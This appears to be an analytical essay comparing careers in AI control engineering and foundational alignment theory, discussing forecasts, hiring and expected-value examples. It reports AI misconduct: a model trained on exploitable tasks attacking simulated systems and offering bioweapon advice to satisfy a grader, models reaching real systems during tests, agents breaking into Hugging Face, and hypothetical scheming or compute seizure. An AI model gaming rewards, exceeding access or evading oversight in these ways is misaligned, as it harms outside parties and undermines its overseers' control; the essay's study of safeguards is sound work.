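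Carlsmith also works on Claude's character, according to Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026). At DeepMind, Iason Gabriel leads work on AI and morality, and Henry Shevlin studies machine consciousness and relationships between people and AI, among other subjects. DeepMind's philosophers also study the ethics of self-driving vehicles and run workshops on moral imagination for engineers, according to *Від безробітних до затребуваних*, the Ukrainian magazine Фокус's summary of a New York Times report.

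Other philosophers work for AI companies part-time. Samuel Elgin, who commented on the Daily Nous list, gives a model a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its argument, and writes a report on its reasoning. This is close to the evaluation that Carlsmith recommends, though Elgin does none of the programming. Фокус reports that the philosopher David Chalmers told the New York Times that demand for philosophers with training in AI exceeds supply. But a doctoral student in AI ethics commented on the same list that most jobs at AI companies seemed to require programming experience. The shortage may therefore be of people who can do both philosophy and programming.

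Some critics suspect companies of hiring philosophers to look responsible, a practice called "ethics-washing". The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports this criticism and a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. The Daily Nous post names no philosophers then working at OpenAI, but its list is incomplete and Altman may have been counting people who were only consulted. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney who used to supervise one of the hires, Shevlin, told Observer that the companies were hiring people who really probe the issues.

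Even if the hiring is sincere, most of this isn't the work Dai wants done. A chatbot's honesty and manners are among the first things users notice, so a company already has plenty of reason to improve them. In the discussion of his list, Dai wrote that alignment work inside AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems. He would make exceptions for people who can explain why their work isn't on legible problems, or who make illegible problems clear to their colleagues. Shevlin's work on machine consciousness might be an exception, since a company could easily deploy an AI without knowing whether it can suffer.

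Carlsmith's essay on human-like philosophy comes closer still, explaining to a wide audience why an AI's philosophical judgement, a problem on Dai's list, could matter for safety. Dai welcomed the attention despite his objections. Carlsmith wrote the essay in his own name, not for Anthropic. When a reader suggested that someone could study illegible problems and then join Anthropic to explain them to its staff, Dai said he hoped Carlsmith would do more of this. Outsiders can't tell how much he does, because conversations with colleagues don't appear in a job description or a published constitution. Governments and the public also need to understand these problems, and philosophers employed by AI companies may not be the best people to tell them that a product should be delayed.

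## The case for control and engineering skills

People who favour control want safeguards that companies can start using now. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, published by Redwood Research in January 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued that AI companies should adopt safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to subvert them. They thought companies could do this without any fundamental research breakthrough, at least for the first AIs useful enough to transform science or the economy. If they are right, much of the remaining work is careful experiment and engineering, which more people know how to teach than the kind of philosophy Carlsmith wants.

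### What the work asks of people

An experimenter has to find a comparison that tests a worry. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic suspected that a model that gets away with cheating in training becomes more willing to do harm elsewhere. Models learn much of their behaviour from automatically scored practice tasks, some of which have faults that let a model score well without doing the work. The researchers trained a large model on 80 of these faulty tasks and observed it in simulated situations, some of which resembled that summer's security incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model attacked simulated computer systems and was willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that the company sells behaved as badly.

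Without the earlier version of the model, nobody could tell whether the faulty tasks had caused the behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how much harm a few faulty tasks do when mixed with many sound ones, so a good experimenter would want to vary the proportion next.

Someone who builds evaluations has to foresee how a test could go wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that each task is possible, because models given an impossible task often look for other ways to finish it.

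Evaluators also do a good deal of writing, because they have to explain their results to people who have never run a model. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, a page about one of the company's evaluation teams, describes researchers turning technical findings into evidence for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry.

Security engineers increasingly have to protect a company's computers from its own models as well as from thieves. At Anthropic, they have reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights (the numbers that make up a model), blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and retired old infrastructure. They also need colleagues to accept such measures, since a researcher whose experiments take twice as long under a new rule will soon ask for an exemption. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, apparently a guide for job candidates, describes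 one team's goal as making "the secure thing easy and the easy thing secure".

Working in a large codebase that a company relies on every day is harder to practise at home. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff found that some training runs had accidentally trained a model on its own written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Staff already understood the danger, but they had to trace the cause to several configuration errors in code that had grown messy over time. They froze changes to the training tasks for about a month, rebuilt the software, and found faults in more than 10 per cent of the tasks.

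Such a repair requires cooperation as well as coding. The people who checked the tasks needed the task writers to test and fix them. Anthropic also expects many of the goals in its published safety roadmap to require people from many departments. MATS interviewed employers and found demand for engineers who can write code for different time horizons, which includes knowing when a quick script is enough for one experiment and when colleagues will have to maintain the code for years.

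### Research posts and implementation posts

Implementation jobs, in which engineers build safety methods into a company's products, are the hardest to prepare for. MATS concluded that nobody can study this work outside the leading companies. Engineers need the company's own models and systems to practise it. Research jobs are more open to outsiders, particularly those with expertise in a specific area, such as evaluating language models.

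The table is a rough guide to where people can learn each skill.

| Skill | Where people mainly use it | Can they learn it outside an AI company? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments on current models | Research posts | Yes, using publicly available models and a modest computing budget |
| Building evaluations | Research posts | Mostly, because independent organisations also do this work |
| Security engineering | Implementation posts | The general skill, yes; defending against a company's own AI systems, only partly |
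| Working in a large codebase | Both, but especially implementation posts | Partly, at a large software company or on a big public project |
| Making a model safer without making it less useful | Implementation posts | Hardly at all |

Someone who wants an implementation job may do better to spend several years at a large software company than to take a second fellowship. A 2025 hiring call, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, asked for a strong background in machine learning but "no specific safety experience". Anthropic seems to have thought that, at least for those jobs, good engineers could learn about safety after joining.

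Fellowships could teach some of the missing skills. Employers suggested to MATS that fellows share a computing cluster and a large codebase, propose changes to the code, and deal with the problems that arise when many people work on the same software. This would also be good practice for research engineers, but it wouldn't teach fellows how a particular company trains its models.

### From quick results to safer research

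The first argument for training more people in these skills is that the work produces results and feedback quickly. Within about a month of disclosing its July incidents, Anthropic had built software that detects when a model tries to leave its test environment, moved its riskiest internal tests to better-isolated systems, and restarted those tests. People doing this work soon find out whether the software runs and whether it raises too many false alarms, while a theorist may wait years for comparable feedback. But engineers learn much more slowly whether a safeguard would stop a highly capable model that was trying to defeat it, because they can't safely wait for one to try.

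Companies can also use the results on systems they already have. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that by August 2026, Anthropic's employees were directing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that worked about six times as many hours as the employees did. Anthropic acknowledges that an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, according to Astera's Russian summary of the same study, *В Anthropic доля начинающих технических специалистов снизилась до 9%*. But in some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week. A better monitoring tool could help those teams as soon as it was ready.

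Control would still be useful if alignment remained unsolved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's next model has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster because it is misaligned, and that good safeguards would prevent three-quarters of such disasters. The safeguards would reduce the risk to 5 per cent. If alignment researchers had already reduced the risk to 4 per cent, the same safeguards would reduce it to 1 per cent, preventing a fifth as much harm. Control is therefore worth most to people who expect alignment to go badly, as long as the safeguards would work on the model.

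Finally, companies hope that AI systems will do much of the later alignment research, but those systems may themselves be misaligned. Defenders of control think people could plausibly get useful alignment research even from a model that was scheming against them. They also argue that control protects the research already under way, since a model that secretly took over a large share of a company's computing power could end it.

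The least certain part of the case is the claim that control makes conceptual skills less urgent. An engineer can limit which files an untrusted model can change, but those limits don't show whether a theory the model has written is sound. Someone still has to judge the theory, and if they can check it only by argument, they will need conceptual skills. Control could still give them more time and more help.

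### What companies did in 2026

In early April, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic began one of its largest staffing changes. Its security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, and the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security. Anthropic says it did this because its new model, Mythos, had become valuable enough to attract well-equipped attackers, and because its use of agents had outgrown its methods for monitoring them. Most teams had met the targets for returning to their old work by early summer.

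In mid-July, before it disclosed its own incidents, Anthropic was also hiring 32 specialists to prevent misuse of its models for purposes such as cybercrime and nuclear weapons development. The figure is from the OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, so it may be inaccurate. This hiring and the April transfers suggest that demand was already growing before the incidents became public.

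More transfers came later. In an essay on 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that make its models more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. This second group alone was more than twice McAleese's count of the company's safety staff in 2025, though his count was probably too low.

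Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). When StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether the company had reached a natural gap between training runs. Another pointed out that moving so many researchers was itself a sacrifice. That is a fair reply, but April's transfers lasted only a few months, and it's too early to know how long these will last.

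Anthropic found these people, more than 100 of them, among its own staff, and they already knew the company's systems. That is about as many people as finish four ARENA courses. Demand for safety engineering can therefore rise steeply without creating many openings for outsiders. Beginners' share of Anthropic's new technical staff also fell from 27 per cent to 9 per cent between January 2025 and June 2026. Astera notes that the company's researchers couldn't establish whether AI had caused the fall, because the business was growing and changing its priorities at the same time.

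In November, Anthropic advertised research placements of six weeks to six months for professors, founders of technology companies and very experienced engineers, at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Applicants didn't need a background in machine learning. Anthropic explained that, as models improve, AI research depends increasingly on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in other quantitative fields are often good at both. This is surprisingly close to Wentworth's wish to recruit people with a physicist's skills, although he wanted them to work mostly apart from the existing field.

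OpenAI's intentions are harder to judge. Over the summer, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the former employees say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while the company says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

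These disputes give an applicant good reason to ask how much influence OpenAI's safety engineers have, and whether they can discuss their work with people outside the company. The disputes don't show that OpenAI wants fewer safety engineers.

### Does control only help with early systems?

Greenblatt and Shlegeris claimed only that control could work for early systems, and critics doubt that this is enough. In the online dispute about the ILIAD conference, one participant suggested that AIs capable of overthrowing a civilisation may be qualitatively different from AIs that only cause it problems. If so, experience with the less dangerous AIs may prepare researchers poorly for the more dangerous ones.

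Safeguards are also difficult to test against a model more capable than the testers. A fast model might do the equivalent of three months' thinking about a situation that has existed for less than three months, which no human tester could do. Defenders of control accept that this is a serious concern, but they hope that if they evaluate safeguards conservatively enough, the results will carry over to later systems.

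The early period may also be short. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Safeguards that would have stayed adequate for four years at the old pace would last only two at the new one.

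Defenders can reply that those two years might be when AI first gives people substantial help with alignment, and that a disaster during that time would prevent anyone from solving the later problems. This is a good reason to have strong control teams now, but a weaker reason to train a beginner who will need two years to become useful. However, much of what the beginner learned would still apply later, because people will need to run sound experiments and secure computers even after today's safeguards are obsolete.

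### Could it create false confidence?

Another participant in the ILIAD dispute called control pointless or possibly bad, because it makes things look safer than they are and doesn't address the real problem. Suppose a safeguard stops 98 of 100 simulated attacks, and the company's leaders take this as a reason to deploy a more capable model. The safeguard would stop only 60 of 100 attacks by that model. If the leaders would otherwise have waited, the safeguard has made the world less safe. This resembles Dai's argument about solving problems that leaders can already see, and it also applies to alignment methods that pass their tests.

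Anthropic's experience gives the critics some support, because two of its safeguards were weaker than people had assumed. Before the July incidents, its cybersecurity tests relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed real faults in training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

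Control researchers can answer that they look for this kind of weakness. Because they treat the model as an adversary, their tests should produce evidence of danger as well as reassurance, which is an advantage over tests that rely on the model cooperating. But this only helps if the people who decide on deployment hear about the failures, and staff may find it hard to tell them when their employer wants to launch a product.

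Outside researchers can help here. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni, one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed, said he worried that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI says it remains committed to bringing in outside evaluators. If companies keep giving outside researchers access, some of the most useful people in this field will be engineers who can understand an unfamiliar company's records and don't mind delivering bad news.

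### Would companies pay for it anyway?

Some of this work would clearly happen without alignment training programmes. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Audit, Security GRC* (2026) offered $255,000 to $270,000 a year for help running security audits, including audits against American rules on health data. Customers and regulators expect such audits, so Anthropic would surely find someone to run them. A person who cares deeply about AI risk might do the job somewhat better, but another hire would provide most of the same value.

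Companies don't always pay for monitoring, though, even when they have good commercial reasons to. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say no extra security measures followed. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) relies on anonymous sources for much of this account, but the reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns.

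A company may well fund the work after an incident, but that is too late for the people the incident harms. Building a safeguard six months earlier could therefore be very valuable, even if the company would have built it eventually.

More engineers might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI already employed people who could see the problem, but their managers overruled them. It was short of people with the authority to delay a test. Ten more people giving the same warning might have been harder to ignore, or managers might have overruled them too.

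In early 2026, Anthropic wanted to check its training tasks but was producing them faster than its staff and software could check them. Another good engineer could have reduced that backlog immediately. An applicant choosing between two safety jobs could ask each team what it has decided to fix but hasn't had time for, and whether it has ever stopped a launch.

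## Whether foundational work can arrive in time

Suppose Joanna starts training as a theorist in January 2027. Her courses and fellowship take a year, and she needs perhaps two more to understand the competing views of the alignment problem. If she then gets a useful result in four years, which would be quick, it will be 2034. Other theorists will still have to check the result, and engineers will have to turn it into a method for training models. If AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives in 2028, her work will come years too late.

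The early arrival of powerful AI is less of a problem for control research than for foundational work, because half-finished control work is still useful. A company that has built two of its four planned safeguards can use those two. But proving three of the four steps in an argument that an AI will keep its goals while it rewrites itself doesn't show that it will keep them.

The objection is stronger against training new theorists than against employing existing ones. If three years are left, someone who needs two years of training can contribute for only one, a third of the time a trained researcher has. If twelve years are left, the same person can contribute for ten, or five-sixths of the time. Training also takes mentors' time. So the case for training theorists depends on whether there is more time than the most worried forecasters think, or whether unfinished theory has some value.

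### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI's leaders came to doubt that their own research could succeed in time. In 2020 they said the main research programme they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the institute would put policy first, public communication second and research third.

MIRI's leaders thought alignment research was moving far too slowly to be ready before someone built AI smarter than people, and they expected human extinction as a result. They wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards such AI until people understood it much better, and had found the public and policymakers more receptive than expected. MIRI continued some technical research but doubted it would succeed unless policy gave it more time.

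This is strong evidence for the objection, since MIRI's leaders had spent much of their careers on the work they were demoting. It is weaker evidence for training control researchers instead, because MIRI's leaders turned to governments when they didn't think quicker technical work would be enough either. If governments did agree to a halt, theorists would get the years they lack, so MIRI's new strategy gives others a reason to continue theoretical work.

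### What forecasters expect

Timelines, or forecasts of when AI will have transformative effects, shortened sharply in November 2026 because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

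The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

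They calculated that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4 per cent. Extrapolating the recent pace in a straight line gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the trend in AI company staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. They published quickly and warn that there may be errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

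Other forecasters disagree about the date, and partly about what they are dating.

| Forecaster | When | What would have to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An AI that could replace all of a company's AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a substantial slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An AI that could do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
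| Zvi Mowshowitz | Late 2026 | An AI that could replace all of a company's AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Toby Ord | March 2026 | An AI that could take over the world and was doubling the pace of science | Median 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | An AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
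| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people are overreacting to METR's report. But if there is no slowdown, he would be surprised not to see something close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. Ord gave his median in *Broad Timelines* in March and repeated it to the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July, four months before METR's report. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, also did its survey before the report, and there doesn't seem to be a newer survey.

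The latest forecast dates come from people who recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. This is a reason to shift the dates near 2050 earlier, though forecasters who misjudged those 18 months could still be right about the next 20 years.

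Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the fast forecasts are wrong because AI does much worse on real research than on the tidy tasks that make good benchmarks. He reports that, at OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI Futures Project's scenario implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, whereas METR studied only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they looked at.

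Forecasts of fast progress also change a lot. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027 after a single report. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained that change in April. Both were right to update when the evidence changed, but someone choosing a career that takes ten years to produce results should expect these dates to change again in that time, perhaps several times.

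It's also unclear which milestone is the deadline for theory. Ord told Wiblin that a newly trained superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate, and could need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. That would delay the effects on the economy but wouldn't necessarily give theorists longer, because an AI doesn't need experience of running a large company to design its own successors. Lifland worries that people might lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months. For alignment theory, it's safer to assume that the deadline comes soon after AI takes over AI research.

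### Which work is worth doing early

In 2014, long before these forecasts, Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* when to do different kinds of work. He began with the fact that people see distant problems poorly. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that developers have switched to another kind, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. If she had waited, she could have chosen her work better. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

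Other kinds of work are worth more early. A field heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it changes course. A person who learns a skill at 25 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 45. Early recruits bring in others, and Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. He expected the best career advice to shift over the decades, first favoring building a movement and choosing its direction, then gathering money and influence, and finally specialist technical work.

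Training theorists looks good on this account because it develops people's abilities and increases the number who can do research later, but only if they have time to use what they learn. When Ord wrote his essay, surveys of experts put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. If his own median estimate of 2038 is right, the field is now halfway between his essay and human-level AI. If the AI Futures Project is right, the field has reached the last stage, when Ord would have people do specialist work instead of preparing for it.

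Ord's first point doesn't apply neatly to foundational work. Such work isn't tied to any current model, so it is less likely to become obsolete when the technology changes than a monitoring tool built for one company's agents. But theorists can head in the wrong direction for longer before anyone notices. TsviBT, for one, doubts that agent foundations is the best approach. By Ord's reasoning, a few early theorists who could tell the field that it was on the wrong path would be valuable, even if they never proved anything that a company used.

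### Work that more people can't speed up

Ord also suggested starting early because some research has to happen in order, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, though he was less sure of this reason than of his others. Nate Soares of MIRI later made this idea central to his thinking about alignment. He distinguishes parallel work, which many people can share, from serial work, whose steps must follow one another.

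In Soares's invented example, researchers need 1,000 person-years to align an advanced AI. They can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. Suppose advanced AI is 26 years away. If someone brings its arrival forward by two years, and in exchange researchers complete all 900 person-years of parallel work, they still fail, because the serial work takes 25 years and they have only 24.

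Soares thinks work is usually easier to do in parallel the closer it is to observing current systems. Thousands of people could study the first artificial mind at once, each testing a different part of its behaviour. Work that depends on finding the right concepts is more serial. In the worst case, a generation of researchers has to grow up with a half-right theory before somebody young enough to question it finds a better one. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many people join.

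He used the example against people who speed up AI development in the hope of having better models to study. It also matters for training. Hundreds of engineers could join control research in its last two years and still get a lot done if there were enough people to manage them, but hundreds of theorists arriving then couldn't make up for the 23 years that nobody had used.

However, if the theorists in the same example need 25 years of serial work and have only ten, starting now won't let them finish in time. The argument favours theory only if the time theory needs is close to the time available. Nobody knows how much time it needs, and the 25 years in the example is an invented figure. Soares's historical examples, such as Einstein's general relativity, show that some ideas take years of concentrated thought, but not that alignment needs an idea of that kind. Ord found that examples from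 business involved a couple of years at most.

AI could make an early start on foundational work either more or less valuable. If companies can run a million copies of an AI researcher, each thinking at about human speed, the copies will quickly finish the parallel work, and the serial work will then limit progress. Early human progress on the serial part would be especially valuable in that case. If instead each copy thinks 20 times as fast as a person, 25 years of serial thought would take 15 months, and people would have much less reason to start early.

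People would still have to understand the results. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord pointed out that a researcher who gives a four-hour task to an AI misses what she would have learned by doing it. He also said that nothing speeds up the thinking people do during sleep and breaks, which he credits with many scientific breakthroughs. If people have to judge a new theory before a company relies on it, their work takes up some of the serial time, and only people who have already studied the subject can shorten that part.

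### Planning for several dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of picking one. Well-informed experts disagree, and most are very unsure themselves. When Ord was writing in March, even Kokotajlo gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task within about a year, and a 10 per cent chance that this would take more than 25 years.

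Ord applies this to his own decision about whether to write another book. A book takes about five years to write, find readers and have an effect. He used to think this ruled it out, but he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. When someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after they allow for timelines, because it is often several times better than the next. His list of slow but potentially valuable activities includes foundational research, doctorates and training students in AI safety.

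Slow projects have another disadvantage. Ord expects AI safety to become less neglected, so direct work has extra value now, while few others are doing it. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. For a newcomer who could do useful work on control next year, it is a reason against choosing a slower project.

The 80 per cent figure depends on Ord's dates, which may seem far too late to someone convinced by METR's report. Suppose that person gives equal weight to Ord's forecast and to a much shorter one that leaves only a 10 per cent chance of having five years. A five-year project then keeps 45 per cent of its value (half of 80 plus half of 10). With three-quarters of the weight on the shorter forecast, it keeps 27.5 per cent. They would have to be nearly certain of the shorter forecast to write off the project completely, and forecasters' recent record doesn't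 justify that much certainty.

Foundational work may take ten years rather than five. Ord's median is twelve years away, so by his forecast there's slightly more than an even chance of having ten. If his forecast gets half the weight and the other half goes to one that leaves almost no chance of having ten years, the project keeps a little over a quarter of its value. That is a large loss, but the gap between a person's best and second-best kinds of work can be larger.

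An individual can't easily prepare for both 2028 and 2040. Ord told Wiblin that different people should specialise in different dates, so that the field as a whole covers them. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion, although he takes the early dates much more seriously. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events don't happen in 2027.

Ord suspects that people working on AI safety already lean too heavily towards early dates, though he isn't sure how they all spend their time. If about 30 of the field's 600 technical people are theorists, 5 per cent of its technical workforce is working on theory that may need a decade. The portfolio argument is a good reason to keep that share above zero, but it doesn't settle whether the share should rise to 10 per cent. That depends on how important the theory is and whether extra theorists would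 make progress.

### Leaving unfinished work to AI

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, rejects the assumption in all the replies so far that foundational work has to be finished before transformative AI arrives. He expects AI to take over alignment research eventually, and thinks people will be better at directing it towards subjects they already partly understand. A theory that would take people decades to finish could therefore be worth starting even a few months before AI takes over. If nobody has started it, people will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

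Suppose Joanna spends two years on the tiling problem, which concerns whether an AI's successors keep its goals. She proves nothing new, but she writes down three definitions of "keeping the same goals", shows that two of them allow disastrous successors, and explains what a proof using the third would have to establish. In 2029, someone could give her work to an AI that does research. Without it, the AI might choose one of the two bad definitions because it makes the theorem easy to prove, possibly without anyone noticing.

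Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that AI agents will continue a line of research only if the people in charge of them want them to. If the leaders of AI companies think agent foundations is a waste of time, they won't give it computing power, and all the preparation will have been for nothing. He therefore thinks theorists should put much of their effort into becoming credible and building wide agreement on how their work would help, and that they should also gain the credentials and connections needed to be hired to supervise AI researchers. He suggests postponing engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering much easier, which if anything favours doing theory now.

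John Wentworth disagreed that theorists need to persuade the companies' executives. He argued that several companies have models of similar quality, so as long as one of them sells access, anyone can use a leading model for their own research. He thinks theorists should instead learn to use AIs productively as researchers. Lucas Teixeira answered that once AI can automate research, companies will keep most of their computing power for themselves, and outsiders won't be able to keep up. Thane Ruthenis added that if progress speeds up, being 90 days behind the leading companies could mean a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

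Events since then favour Teixeira and Ruthenis. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration are internal and unreleased, according to The Indian Express. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. Such estimates are unreliable, and coding may gain much more than theory. But they suggest that a theorist outside the company already has a noticeably weaker assistant. If so, Jurkovic's advice is sound, and some theorists need to work inside AI companies or have those companies' trust.

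Charbel-Raphaël, another reader, agreed that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than none, but thought that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. It also takes time away from monitoring current models and from policy work. He worried that the theory might be wrong, and that AI researchers who started from it would then entrench its mistakes. He also suspected that theorists like Nesov's argument because it lets them carry on as before.

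That suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't a refutation, just as an engineer's liking for engineering doesn't refute control. The worry about entrenching mistakes is more serious. Joanna could reduce the danger by recording which approaches failed and why, as well as which one she prefers. An AI that received only her preferred definition would be more likely to repeat her mistakes than one that also received her doubts.

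Other readers doubted that the AI would be trustworthy enough to continue the work. A misaligned AI could steer a theory of alignment towards conclusions that suit it. One reader concluded that the most valuable things to prepare are a way to verify an approach, so that people can safely hand it over to the AI, and early evidence on whether the approach will work at all. This favours theory that ends in proofs, since software can check a formal proof whatever the motives of the AI that wrote it. People, or an AI they have other grounds to trust, would still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions fit a real system.

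Nesov's argument therefore supports training people to state a confused problem clearly, explain what would count as solving it, and recognise a bad solution. This is somewhat different from the training that produces a great theorist over 15 years. Someone might learn these skills for one problem in two or three years, though nobody has tested this.

### Adding deadlines to the example

The invented example had 40 people in foundational work and 200 in control, with one more person adding about w/n. Control therefore had to be 5 times as important to be the better choice for a newcomer. This calculation assumed that both kinds of work would be ready in time. To drop that assumption, we multiply the value of each by the probability that it will be ready in time.

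Suppose foundational work arrives in time with probability 0.25 and control with probability 0.9. The ratio becomes:

5 × 0.25 / 0.9 ≈ 1.4

Control now has to be only 1.4 times as important. Most of the advantage that theory had from being less crowded has gone.

Now suppose that in the other 75 per cent of cases, AI takes up the unfinished theory with probability 0.3, and that the newcomer's contribution is then worth half as much as if people had finished the theory in time. The expected share of its value that foundational work keeps is:

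0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.36

The ratio rises to 5 × 0.36 / 0.9, or about 2.0. On Nesov's argument, theory regains some of its lost value, but well under half. If the probability that AI takes up the work doubled to 0.6, the ratio would be 2.6. If Charbel-Raphaël is right that short timelines cut the value of theory by a factor of ten, and they don't reduce the value of control, the ratio is 0.5, so control is better if it's more than half as important as theory.

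None of these probabilities comes from data, but the example shows that a short deadline weakens the case for theory by a factor of two or three on fairly ordinary assumptions, and that only pessimistic assumptions reverse it completely. A newcomer with twice as much talent for one kind of work as for the other could reasonably choose based on talent.

### What a slowdown would change

A slowdown gives both theorists and control researchers more time. To compare the effects, suppose there's an even chance that transformative AI arrives in the next five years, and if it doesn't, an even chance that it arrives in the five years after that, and so on. Then, as above, foundational work that takes ten years is finished in time with probability 0.25, and control work that takes nine months with probability 0.9. A slowdown pushes every possible arrival date back by the same amount.

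| Length of slowdown | Theory in time | Control in time | Break-even ratio if AI never continues the theory | Break-even ratio if AI may continue it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 90% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| One year | 29% | 100% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Two years | 33% | 100% | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Even a two-year delay hardly changes the choice between the two, but it makes theory more valuable in itself, because theory becomes about a third more likely to be ready in time. The six-week delay that Amodei announced would raise that chance from 25 to 25.4 per cent, and only if every other company delayed for as long.

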